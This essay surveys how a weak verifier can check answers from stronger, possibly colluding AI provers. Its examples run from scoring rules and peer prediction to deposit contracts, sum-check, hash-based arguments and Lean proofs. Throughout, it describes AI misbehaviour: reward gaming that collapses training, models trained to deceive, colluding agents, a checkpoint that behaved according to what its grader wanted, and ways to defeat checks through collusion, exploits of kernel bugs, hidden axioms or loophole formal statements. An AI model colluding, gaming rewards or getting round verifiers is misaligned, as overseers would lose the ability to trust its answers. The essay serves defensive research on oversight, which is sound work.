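- A developer can release a slightly altered version of a penalised model, which then starts with a clean record.

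Using models without memory, as Drexler prefers, would remove the threat of later punishment for a prover that informs on the others. It would also remove the prospect of a better reputation, so the verifier would have to offer a reward that influences the model within a single case.

Collusion is also harder to prevent when the provers are copies of the same model. A copy that expects the others to choose as it does has little reason to fear that one of them will confess first. Copies may also be punished together. MAN could gain by exposing the truck cartel because it escaped its own fine while the other companies still had to pay. But if a developer responds to an exposed lie by retraining or withdrawing the model, the copy that confessed loses as much as the copies that lied. The verifier could ask the developer to spare any model that has a copy willing to confess, but the lying copies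 would then escape punishment too.

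## Rewards that make truth the best answer

A bounty for confession helps only once a pact exists. Computer scientists have also looked for payments that make the truth the most profitable answer from the start. They replace the honest prover with a *rational* one, which does whatever maximises its expected payment under a rule it knows in advance.

*Rational Proofs* (Azar and Micali, 2012) changes the usual story of interactive proofs, in which the wizard Merlin proves things and King Arthur checks them. In this version, Merlin wants money. Arthur runs one quick random test and pays Merlin according to the result. He relies on Merlin's greed and intelligence, rather than his own checking, to get a correct answer.

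### Paying for a fraction

Suppose the verifier wants to know what fraction of the company's 10,000 records show a breach. The true fraction is p, and the prover reports q. The verifier picks one record at random and has an expert read it. The result, b, is 1 if the record shows a breach and 0 otherwise. The prover receives a reward of 1 − (b − q)².

The prover's expected loss, compared with the full payment of 1, is

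p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The report doesn't affect the first term, so reporting q instead of p lowers the prover's average reward by (p − q)², and telling the truth gives the highest average reward. If p is 0.30, the average reward is 0.79 for reporting 0.30 and 0.75 for reporting 0.50.

Economists call such a payment a *proper scoring rule*. Azar and Micali pay twice this amount to learn how many settings of a logical formula's variables make the formula true. The verifier tests one random setting, and the prover sends a single message. Rational proofs can handle exactly the same problems as ordinary interactive proofs when both have many rounds, but under standard assumptions they can handle more when both are limited to a fixed number of rounds.

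A verifier with a rational prover needs only one expert judgement to learn the exact fraction, while one who reads 100 random records without a prover's help learns it only to within about 9 percentage points.

However, the rule rewards the prover for predicting what the expert would find. A model that wrongly estimates the fraction at 0.20 will report 0.20. If the expert learned the law from a faulty textbook, a model that maximizes its reward will report the fraction the expert would find, even if its own information about the law is correct.

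### When an outside gain buys the lie

In the example, reporting 0.50 instead of 0.30 lowers the prover's expected payment by 0.04, so the prover will lie if a competitor of the company offers more than 0.04 for that report. In general, let Δ be the expected payment for the truth minus the expected payment for a particular false answer, and let v be what the prover gains elsewhere from giving that answer. Truth is the best answer only if v is smaller than Δ for every false answer.

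Small falsehoods with large consequences are the hardest to deter. If a firm counts as an offender at 5 percent and the true figure is 6 percent, reporting 4 percent clears the firm and lowers the prover's payment by only 0.0004 points. If a single breach makes the firm an offender, hiding record 6,412 means reporting 0 instead of 1 in 10,000, which lowers the payment by a hundred-millionth of a point. If the prover gains 3 points from that lie, the verifier would have to multiply the payment by more than 300 million to deter it. Checking more records doesn't help unless the verifier also pays more.

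An outside gain can also distort a report slightly. If the company offers 0.1 points for each unit by which the report falls below the truth, the prover's best report is 0.25 instead of 0.30, because it gains 0.005 from the company and loses 0.0025 of its payment from the verifier. Multiplying the verifier's payment by ten shrinks the distortion to half a percentage point but doesn't remove it.

A different rule works much better for a single breach. The verifier could award 1 point for naming a record that the expert confirms as a breach, 0.5 for reporting that the firm is clean, and nothing for a false accusation. A prover that has found record 6,412 then loses 0.5 by hiding it, and a prover that has found nothing does best by reporting that the firm is clean. The verifier needs at most one expert judgement.

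That rule still has to make reading the records worthwhile. If one firm in ten is guilty, a prover that reads everything earns 0.55 on average, while one that reads nothing and always reports "clean" earns 0.5. A prover will skip the reading if the effort outweighs the extra 0.05.

The *utility gap* is the payment a prover loses by misleading the verifier. *Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility Gap Guarantees* lists small gaps as one of two main obstacles to practical use, because an honest prover may earn only a fraction of a cent more than a dishonest one.

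### Paying a team and paying rivals

*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2015) extends the idea to several provers that act as a team. The provers can agree on a plan beforehand but can't communicate once the questions begin. The verifier compares their answers and pays the team a total that is highest only if the verifier learns the truth. Under standard assumptions, such teams can handle more problems than one rational prover, or than several provers in a protocol without payments. Two provers and three rounds of messages are enough to handle all the problems that larger teams can.

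This model allows for collusion, since the provers already pursue a single goal. It requires that the provers be isolated during the questioning and that no outside gain exceed the utility gap.

*Non-Cooperative Rational Interactive Proofs* (2017), by the same three researchers, instead has each prover maximise its own payment. In its example, the first prover must say whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a network so that no two linked points match. It gets $1 for saying no. If it says yes, it must supply a colouring, which the second prover checks. If the second prover approves the colouring, it gets $1 and the first gets $2. If it correctly identifies two linked points of the same colour, it gets $2 and the first gets nothing. If it makes a false accusation, it gets nothing and the first gets $2.

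A selfish second prover will expose a bad colouring, so a selfish first prover won't submit one. But if no valid colouring exists, the two provers together earn $3 if both lie, $2 for an exposed lie, and $1 for an honest "no". Two copies that care only about their total should therefore lie, which makes this protocol unsafe for the team that the 2015 model was built to handle.

### Paying models for each other's reports

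*Peer prediction* rewards a model according to how its report relates to another model's, so the verifier doesn't have to check anything. The simplest version rewards two models whenever their reports match. Suppose half the records show a breach, and each model independently judges 90 percent of them correctly. Honest reports then match 82 percent of the time, but the reports always match if both models write "clean" for every record.

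Writing "clean" every time is an equilibrium, because a model that deviates alone only loses matches. This equilibrium is called uninformative because the reports don't depend on the records. Models trained alike can reach it without communicating, since each only has to predict which answer the other will default to.

A related reward has produced this outcome in training. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, rewarded a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model when an answer matched the majority of its own 32 attempts. The model's accuracy on new competition problems peaked at about double its starting level, and its early progress was similar to that of a model trained on correct answers. On one large set of problems, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 training steps and later collapsed as the reward suddenly rose. The model had learned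 to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

Training doesn't always end this way. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* that models can improve on rewards derived from their own outputs if their earlier training covered the subject well. Qwen models improved this way in mathematics and science, while Llama models did not. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) shows that a bonus for rare answers can prevent the collapse if developers add it at the right stage of the reward calculation, though the model's varied answers may still be false.

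*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a payment that gives nothing for constant answers. For a batch of tasks, the verifier measures how often two models both answer yes, both answer no, or disagree in each direction. It multiplies the two agreement rates and subtracts the product of the two disagreement rates. In the records example, honest models score 0.41 × 0.41 − 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.16, while models that always answer "clean" score 0. The payment is the product of the scores from two separate batches.

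Two colluding models can still outscore honest ones under this rule. If both write "breach" for odd-numbered records and "clean" for even-numbered ones, they score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The proof that truthful reports score highest excludes this strategy by assuming that each report depends only on the model's own judgement of the task. It also assumes that the models' judgements are independent once the truth is fixed. Chen, Zhu and colleagues justify the independence assumption by running the models separately, but the measurements of correlated errors show that separate models often make the same mistakes.

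The test used three models of about 7 billion parameters each to judge a fourth model's answers. The table compares the accuracy of the judges' majority vote with that of the best alternative method and that of the best single judge before the game.

| Question set | Best alternative | Best single judge | Peer elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.0% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
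| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 18.1% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

These gains suggest that the game helps models correct each other's ordinary mistakes. None of the models was trying to deceive, and the method keeps their behaviour close to a starting point that it assumes is truthful.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tested deception in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. A small model, called the expert, predicts one participant's answer before and after seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward grows with how much its answer improves the prediction. For example, if it raises the probability the expert assigns to the first participant's actual answer from 0.2 to 0.4, the reward is the logarithm of 2. An answer that everyone always gives earns nothing, because the expert could already predict it.

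They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to deceive, then retrained it with these scores. The retraining restored most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. In other tests, an ordinary AI judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Results varied by model, with the honest copy outscoring the deceptive copy on 44 to 81 percent of questions across the combinations tested.

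The theorems in that work cover a participant that deceives alone. To test collusion, Qiu and colleagues made one, two or three of four participants deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still earned more at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Every group contained an honest participant, and the deceptive ones followed instructions to mislead instead of looking for the most profitable joint lie.

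### Contracts that reward betrayal

If the verifier has someone who can settle a dispute, it can pay the provers to expose each other. *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017) designs contracts for a client who sends the same computation to two cloud companies. Each company pays a deposit before starting. If the answers match, the client pays both and returns the deposits. If they differ, a trusted third party repeats the computation. The company that lied loses its deposit, which covers the third party's fee, and the rest goes to the honest company.

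Suppose each company earns 10 for the job and spends 6 on computing it. The deposit is 40 and the third party charges 25. A lie costs nothing to make up. The table shows each company's profit, with A's first.

| | B honest | B lies |
|---|---|---|
| **A honest** | 4, 4 | 19, −40 |
| **A lies** | −40, 19 | 10, 10 |

The two companies would earn more if both told the same lie than if both were honest. But each earns more by being honest, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it helps the client. In general, the deposit has to exceed the cost of the computation plus the third party's fee, which total 31 here.

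The companies can respond with a secret contract of their own, in which each puts down a second deposit and loses it by breaking the pact. A large enough deposit makes betrayal unprofitable. Dong and colleagues therefore add a third contract, which exempts one company from punishment if it submits the agreed lie but reports the pact to the client. The informer has kept its side of the secret contract, so it gets its second deposit back, and it also collects a reward. Since each company expects the other to inform, neither wants to propose a pact.

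The analysis assumes that the companies receive no outside money. If the accepted lie is worth a further v to each company, they each earn 10 + v by lying together, and the deposit has to exceed 31 + v to make betrayal more attractive. Dong and colleagues also suggest raising the deposit, but the client has to know roughly how large v is.

A larger deposit doesn't help when the copies pursue one goal. Together they earn 20 by lying, 8 by being honest and −21 if one betrays the other. The last figure doesn't depend on the deposit, because the honest copy gains what the lying copy loses, minus the fee. If the client instead pays the informer with its own money, the copies can stage a pact and expose it for profit.

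Random audits work better against such a team. If the third party also repeats some computations when the answers match, and both liars lose their deposits when an audit catches them, the pair's expected profit from lying falls below 8 once the audit rate exceeds 12 percent. This treats the two copies as a single prover and requires a trusted party that can work out the right answer.

In *Breaking the Secret* (2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues applied deposits and whistleblower rewards to robots and other physical agents controlled by language models. They report that the scheme reduced collusion to about the level of a group that doesn't collude. Their design assumes that each agent is an independent party with its own payoff, but agents running different models don't necessarily behave that way. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient pricing agents charged about 22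 percent more than the competitive price. Replacing one with an impatient agent cut the markup to 10 percent, but pairing patient models of 32 and 14 billion parameters left it at 21 percent.

### When the payment is a training signal

A reward may not motivate a language model the way money motivates a cloud company, because the model receives nothing it can spend and has no deposit to lose.

Training strengthens the answers that receive more reward, whether or not the model is aiming for reward. The reward for truth therefore doesn't have to outweigh the model's other aims, as long as the model sometimes gives the true answer. But the difference in reward has to be distinguishable from noise. In the example where the true figure is 6 percent and the model reports 4 percent, the difference is only 0.0004, and it would take roughly two million graded attempts at each answer to distinguish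 it clearly from chance.

After training, the model acts on the habits it learned, which may not match the current reward. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) found a similar effect in groups of language-model agents. Collusion that had formed under a reward continued after the reward stopped, even when the researchers told the agents about the change. It also persisted in the remaining agent when the researchers replaced its partner, but it ended when they wiped the agents' memory.

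Reward-seeking models come closest to the theory's rational prover. One example is the late o3 checkpoint that kept or broke its promise depending on what it believed its grader wanted. A well-designed reward could work as intended on such models. But if one finds a way to tamper with the grader, the extra reward it could get by tampering becomes an outside gain too.

Despite these objections, the guarantee still holds for provers that know the answer, respond to the payment, and would lose more in payment by lying than they would gain elsewhere. It also holds for colluding provers if the payment is designed for a team. The verifier can reduce the outside gain by mixing real cases with test cases. If only one firm in 100 is real and the model can't tell which, a lie that would gain it 3 points on the real firm gains only 0.03 on average, well below the 0.5 it loses by hiding a breach. A lie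 that would gain 100 points still averages 1 point, so the model would do better by lying.

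## Soundness against a single dishonest prover

Paying a prover for the truth fails when the prover can earn more elsewhere by lying. An interactive proof avoids this weakness because it is sound whatever the prover wants. If a formula or a program can settle a claim, a weak verifier can question a single, much stronger prover and reject almost every lie.

### The sum-check protocol

Suppose a formula g gives a number for each setting of 40 yes-or-no inputs, and a prover claims to know the sum of g over all the settings. There are about a trillion settings, too many for the verifier to add up. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1990) introduced a way to check the sum in which the verifier evaluates g only once.

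An example with two inputs is enough to show the method. Let g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + 2x₁, with all arithmetic modulo 97, meaning that each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 97. Setting each input to 0 or 1 gives the four values 0, 0, 2 and 3, which add up to 5. A dishonest prover claims that the total is 6.

1. The verifier asks for the total as a polynomial in x₁, with both values of x₂ already added in. The true answer is g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 2X + 3X = 5X. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, and 5X gives only 0 + 5 = 5. The prover therefore has to send a false polynomial, such as 6X, which gives 0 + 6 = 6.
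2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 96, say 10, and puts it in place of x₁. According to the prover's polynomial, g(10, 0) + g(10, 1) is 60. It is really 50, so the prover now has a new false total to defend.
3. The verifier asks for g(10, X). The true answer is 10X + 20, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 50. The prover has to reach 60, so it sends 20X + 20.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 7. The prover's polynomial gives 160, which is 63 modulo 97. The verifier works out g(10, 7) itself, gets 90, and rejects the claim.

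The lie succeeds only if a false polynomial matches the true one at the number the verifier picks. The polynomials here have degree 1, so they are straight lines, and two different lines meet at most once. The lines 5X and 6X meet only at 0. The prover could choose another false line, but it has to send it before it sees the random number, and any false line matches the true one at no more than one of the 97 possible numbers. If the lines don't match at the number picked in the first round, the prover gets one more chance in the second. It therefore escapes detection with probability at most 1/97 + 1/97 = 2/97, or about 2 percent.

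With n inputs and polynomials of degree at most d in each, the probability that the verifier accepts a false total is at most nd divided by the modulus, which must be prime. For 40 inputs, degree 3 and a modulus near 2^61, this probability is less than one in ten quadrillion.

Polynomials help because they turn a small lie into errors in many places. A random sample of records will probably miss a single hidden breach, since the breach leaves the other records unchanged. In the sum-check protocol, by contrast, a prover whose total is wrong by 1 must send a polynomial that is wrong at at least 96 of the 97 possible numbers.

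This calculation doesn't depend on who chose the false polynomials. Even if twenty models agreed on them in advance, or all made the same mistake, each false polynomial would still match the true one for at most one number. The correlation between the models' errors, which mattered so much when the verifier compared their reports, therefore doesn't affect the figure of 2/97.

However, the provers must not be able to predict the verifier's random numbers. A prover that knew the first number would be 0 could send 6X and get away with the lie every time.

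### From counting to IP = PSPACE

The sum-check protocol can also check claims about logical formulas, because these formulas can be written as polynomials. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. The polynomial for a formula is then 1 for every setting of the variables that makes the formula true and 0 for every other setting, so its sum over all settings is the number that make the formula true. For "x or y", the sum is 3.

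The claim that a formula is never true can be restated as a claim that a total is 0. Like "the firm is clean", such a claim can be refuted by one counterexample, but no known kind of short written proof can confirm it in every case. An interactive proof can confirm it using one round per variable.

Shamir (1990), in *IP = PSPACE*, extended the method to chains of alternating conditions, like the ones in the debate game, where Alice needs a statement that works against every reply by Bob. For "every y", the polynomial multiplies the values at y = 0 and y = 1, and for "some y", it combines them with the rule for "or". Each step can double the degree, so after 40 steps the prover might have to send a polynomial with a trillion terms. Shamir avoided this by rewriting the formula first. In a simpler version by Alexander Shen, the prover keeps the degree low by replacing x² with x, which makes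 no difference when x is 0 or 1. The verifier tests each replacement with another random number.

One prover can therefore convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. Debate can also solve any problem in PSPACE, but only if one of the debaters is honest.

The single-prover method requires the verifier to evaluate the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1, as it did for g(10, 7). An expert can decide whether record 6,412 shows a breach, but there is no formula for that judgement that the verifier could evaluate at 10 and 7. Claims that depend on human judgement therefore need other methods.

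### Provers that can do the work

As in the original debate game, an honest prover that follows Shamir's protocol may need exponentially many steps, even for a problem that an ordinary computer can solve quickly. In *Delegating Computation*, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2008) designed a protocol for provers with only ordinary computing power, whom they called "muggles" after the non-magical people in Harry Potter. Researchers call such protocols *doubly efficient* because the honest prover does only a reasonable amount of extra work and the verifier does much less work than it would take to run the computation.

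The protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each layer adds or multiplies numbers from the layer below:

1. The prover states the output. The verifier treats the values in the top layer as points on a polynomial and picks a random point on it.
2. The value at that point is a sum over the layer below. The prover and verifier run the sum-check protocol on this sum, which leaves a claim about a single random point in the lower layer.
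3. They repeat this layer by layer until they reach the input.
4. The verifier has the input, so it checks the last claim itself.

If the output is false, the claim at each layer down to the input is also false, unless a random number happens to favor the prover. For a circuit with S gates, D layers and n inputs, the prover's time is polynomial in S, while the verifier's time is roughly (n + D) times a factor polynomial in log S. The circuit must have a regular structure that a short program can describe.

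Suppose the company made 10,000 payments, and a fixed formula flags any pair that looks like one payment split in two to stay below a disclosure limit. The verifier can read all the payments but can't compare all of the roughly 50 million pairs. A prover that claims there are no suspicious pairs does the comparisons and then proves the result. The comparisons can run in parallel, and 26 layers of additions are enough to combine their results, so the circuit is shallow and the verifier saves a great deal of work. The two servers that agreed on a false total would have deceived the referee in refereed delegation, but in this protocol the verifier could question either server alone and reject that total.

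The saving disappears when each step of a long program depends on the one before, because the circuit is then about as deep as the program is long. *Constant-Round Interactive Proofs for Delegating Computation* (Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, 2016) gave a protocol for such programs when they use little memory. The original prover was also too slow for practical use. *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler, 2012) reduced its running time to about S log S, where log S is about 27 for a circuit with 100 million gates. Later systems removed the log S factor for many circuits.

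### Succinct arguments

Cryptography lets the verifier check even deep computations with little work. Joe Kilian showed how in 1992, using the PCP (probabilistically checkable proof) theorem. By this theorem, anyone with an ordinary proof can rewrite it in a longer form that spreads any error across the text. A verifier who reads a few random symbols of the longer version then rejects a false proof at least half the time.

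This works only if the text is fixed before the verifier chooses where to look, and the text may be far too long to send. In Kilian's protocol, the prover commits to it with a hash tree:

1. The prover divides the long proof into pieces and computes a short fingerprint of each with a hash function. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single fingerprint, the root, remains.
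2. It sends the verifier the root, which is usually 32 bytes long.
3. The verifier picks a few random places in the proof.
4. The prover sends the symbols at those places, along with the neighbouring fingerprints on the path from each symbol to the root.
5. The verifier recomputes each path, compares the result with the root, and checks the symbols.

For a proof of a billion symbols, the tree has 30 levels, so each opened place takes about 960 bytes of fingerprints. If one test reads four symbols and misses a false proof half the time, 40 tests bring the chance of missing it below one in a trillion and require 160 openings, or about 150 kilobytes of fingerprints. The verifier's work grows with the logarithm of the proof's length, and the depth of the computation no longer matters.

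In exchange, soundness is now only computational, because it depends on the prover being unable to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

In *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000), Silvio Micali removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact. The prover applies the hash function to the root and uses the output in place of the verifier's random choices. It can then publish a single short message that anyone can check later. This message is called a SNARG (succinct non-interactive argument). Many blockchains depend on SNARGs. Developers can also use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer, but this doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

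When the verifier observes every attempt, 40-bit security is enough, meaning that a false proof passes with probability 2^-40. Without a live verifier, a dishonest prover can test false proofs in private until one passes, which takes about 18 minutes at a billion attempts per second. Guan and colleagues note that Flock, a recent system that works without a live verifier, therefore aims for 128-bit security by default, which would take the same prover far longer than the age of the universe to overcome.

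The hash output must also behave like a random choice the prover can't plan for. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that this can fail for a widely studied argument built on the protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. For any hash function, they could rewrite a program as an equivalent one for which a false output passes the check. Verifiers are exposed to this attack if they let an untrusted model write the program as well as prove its output. The attack doesn't work on the interactive version of the protocol, because the verifier chooses its random numbers only after the prover has committed itself.

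### AI attacks on the assumptions

The Exponential Time Hypothesis, one of the conjectures that AI systems have recently overturned, is about a problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether any setting of n yes-or-no variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition is on three variables. According to the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an AI-generated proof that this is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) and OpenAI's paper both have formal versions in Lean, a system for checking proofs by computer.

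OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to roughly n log log n / √(log n), according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two complexity theorists. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali soon posted simpler proofs, and Cook (2026) reported another simplification in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the first announcements. OpenAI also arranged for Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis in 1999, to study the proof with Ryan Williams.

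This result gives nobody a practical way to forge a hash-based proof. A search for two texts with the same fingerprint can be written as a 3-SAT problem, so a fast enough algorithm would be a threat. But Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, and the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. Cryptographic theory also usually assumes only that attacks take longer than polynomial time, which is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The new algorithm is consistent with that assumption because it also takes longer than polynomial time.

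Elliptic curves are in a worse position. A curve turns a secret number into a public point, and recovering the number from the point is the discrete logarithm problem. In late October, researchers in Bochum built on the 3-SAT work to solve this problem on curves over b-bit prime fields in expected time 2^O(b/(log b)^(1/4)), according to kjfriedo's Slovak-language report, *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*. kjfriedo adds that neither this work nor a follow-up from Zhejiang University estimates how much computation breaking P-256, a common 256-bit curve, would take, and that nobody has publicly recovered a key.

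The gain in this formula grows extremely slowly with b. For b = 256, the fourth root of log b is about 1.7, and doubling it would require b = 2^128. The formula leaves out constant factors, so it can't be used on its own to determine how hard a real 256-bit curve is to break.

The warnings of early December suggest that someone has a more practical attack. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) also urged operators of sensitive government systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once. It listed algorithms to look for, and from that list Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that 256-bit curves are broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought.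 Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency had already preferred larger curves in its earlier guidance.

Cook (2026), in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific*, described an unconfirmed rumour that an attack on an N-bit curve takes about 2^(N/3) steps instead of 2^(N/2). A 256-bit curve would then offer 85 bits of security instead of 128, and Cook estimated that breaking one key would cost between $10 million and $1 billion.

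*Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Foundation warned that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system behind some privacy applications. The Foundation told users of one of these applications, Tornado Cash, to withdraw their money, but described the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets as safe. Tornado Cash users withdraw money by proving that they made some earlier deposit, without revealing which one. The proofs are succinct arguments built on a *pairing*, an operation available only on special curves. A pairing translates the discrete logarithm problem into another kind of arithmetic, where different algorithms can attack it, so a pairing curve can be weaker than an ordinary curve of the same size.

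A broken curve is especially serious for this type of argument. The argument's designers publish curve points that hide secret numbers, then destroy the numbers. Anyone who recovers the numbers can forge a proof of any false claim, and the forgery will pass the normal check. A single successful attack would therefore let a prover forge every later proof that uses the same published points.

The systems differ greatly in how far these results affect them:

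| Proof system | What soundness requires | Effect of the 2026 results |
|---|---|---|
| Sum-check and doubly-efficient proofs with a live verifier | Random numbers the prover can't predict | None |
| Kilian's hash-tree argument | A hash function without findable collisions | No practical attack |
| Micali's one-message version | The same, and hash outputs that act like random choices | No practical attack |
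| Arguments based on pairings | A curve with hard discrete logarithms | Attackers who can break the curve can forge proofs |

A verifier that can interact with its prover in real time doesn't need any of the assumptions now in doubt. For short proofs of deep computations, hash functions are currently the safer choice, though this depends on what unreleased models can do.

### Proofs checked by a small program

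Mathematicians routinely use an untrusted prover with a simple verifier. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a formal language, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. The software that searches for the proof can be complicated or dishonest, because the kernel checks only the resulting proof.

This kind of proof can be written down in a book. The prover sends one message, the verifier needs no random numbers or cryptography, and the soundness error is zero if the kernel is correct. The main disadvantage is that the kernel has to read the whole proof. A model may also need a lot of effort to write every step in a form the kernel accepts.

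On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with code that a computer can check, according to *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) by the Xena Project, which promotes proof assistants among mathematicians.

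That leaves roughly 325 papers with checkable code and 400 without. A wrong sign in a formal proof makes a step fail, and the kernel rejects the proof. The error can survive only if it is in the statement or in a part of the paper that the code doesn't cover. For the 400 papers without code, a reader has to follow the argument or trust the model's average accuracy. Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but this counts only errors found within a day.

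A reliable checker also makes an unreliable prover useful. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and the model made progress on fewer than one in ten. When OpenAI published ten earlier results with Lean proofs, it put the cost at under $2,000 each. Willison (2026) noted that the company hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success. Failed attempts raise the cost of finding a proof, but they don't weaken a proof that the kernel accepts.

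Experts have begun to rely on kernels before they understand a result. In 2016, the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about quantum games and left a stronger version open. He writes in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* that when he heard of OpenAI's proof of the stronger version, he presumed it was correct because "there's supposedly a Lean formalization", though he would need time to digest it. The inference is reasonable for an expert, but a supposed formalization doesn't give him the kernel's guarantee, which applies only to someone who has run the kernel and read the statement.

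### Bugs in the kernel

Kernels are programs and can have bugs. Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues (2020) reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* that developers of Coq, another proof assistant, had found about one critical bug a year in its kernel. A critical bug may let someone prove a contradiction, from which every statement follows, including false ones.

These bugs have caused little trouble for human mathematicians, who are unlikely to hit one by accident while proving something they believe. Their experience is weaker evidence about a model in training. The model may attempt millions of proofs, and one that exploits a bug earns the same reward as a real one, so training could make the model more likely to look for bugs.

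The verifier can check the same proof with a second kernel written by other people. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents an independent checker that can verify Lean's main mathematical library and runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original. To be accepted, a false proof then has to exploit errors in both programs. Separately written programs can still fail on the same input, as Knight and Leveson's experiment showed, but two small programs with exact rules leave much less room for shared mistakes than two language models do.

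Some attacks avoid the kernel. A Lean file can contain programs that run during checking, and these can add a theorem that the kernel never checked. A proof can also add its own axioms, including one that assumes the result. The verifier should therefore run the finished proof through a fresh copy of the kernel on a protected machine and list every axiom the proof uses.

### When the formal statement means something else

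A kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the verifier intended. Suppose the company may pay out at most 1,000,000 euros and has paid 1,200,000. The verifier wants a proof that the payments are within the limit and accepts "the limit minus the payments is at least 0" as the formal version.

With ordinary numbers, the difference is −200,000 and the statement is false. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at 0. If the statement uses them, the difference is 0 and the statement is true whatever the company paid. A model can prove it in one line, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. Lean also defines division by zero as 0, which can cause similar surprises. A statement is also empty if its conditions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction.

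OpenAI's Lean proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false has a slightly weaker bound than its paper, so the kernel confirms that the hypothesis is false but doesn't confirm the paper's exact figure. In a note, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the intended result by hand and found it correct for the weaker bound, but did not assess the proof itself. Having a person check the statement and a program check the proof is sensible because a statement is usually much shorter than its proof.

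The verifier still has to read every definition the statement uses. Definitions from a large public library are safer than new ones, since many people have used them and would probably have noticed an error. New definitions need more care, especially if the prover wrote them.

Shared errors and collusion can return when the question is translated into Lean. If one model writes the translation and two others confirm it, all three may overlook the rule about subtraction or choose the version that is easy to prove. No kernel protects the verifier from either problem, so the formal statement has to come from the verifier or from a source it trusts as much as itself.

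### Models that prove their own answers

A model can also learn to supply a proof with each answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) calls such systems *self-proving models*. The verifier is a fixed procedure with ordinary soundness, but completeness is weaker than usual because the model only has to give a correct answer and a successful proof with high probability over some range of typical inputs.

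They tested the idea on the greatest common divisor, the largest number that divides two given numbers. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The model must also give two integers to multiply the inputs by so that the results add up to the answer. Here they are 1 and −1, because 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53. The verifier checks this equation and checks that 53 divides both inputs. The equation implies that any number dividing both inputs also divides 53, so no common divisor can be larger. A wrong answer therefore can't pass, and the verifier needs only a little arithmetic.

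A small transformer with about 6 million parameters learned to give the right divisor for almost all inputs, but it couldn't necessarily prove its answers. After training on examples of accepted proofs, it proved about 60 percent of them. Further training that rewarded it whenever the verifier accepted a proof raised this to about 78 percent. The best result, about 96 percent, came from training on examples that also included the intermediate steps of the calculation.

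Average accuracy and a guarantee for each answer are useful in different ways. Suppose one model is right on 99.8 percent of a million test questions but gives no proofs. A user who accepts all its answers will accept 2,000 wrong ones and can't tell which they are. If the self-proving model gives an acceptable proof for 96 percent of the questions, the user can rely on all 960,000 accepted answers but has to find another way to answer the other 40,000 questions.

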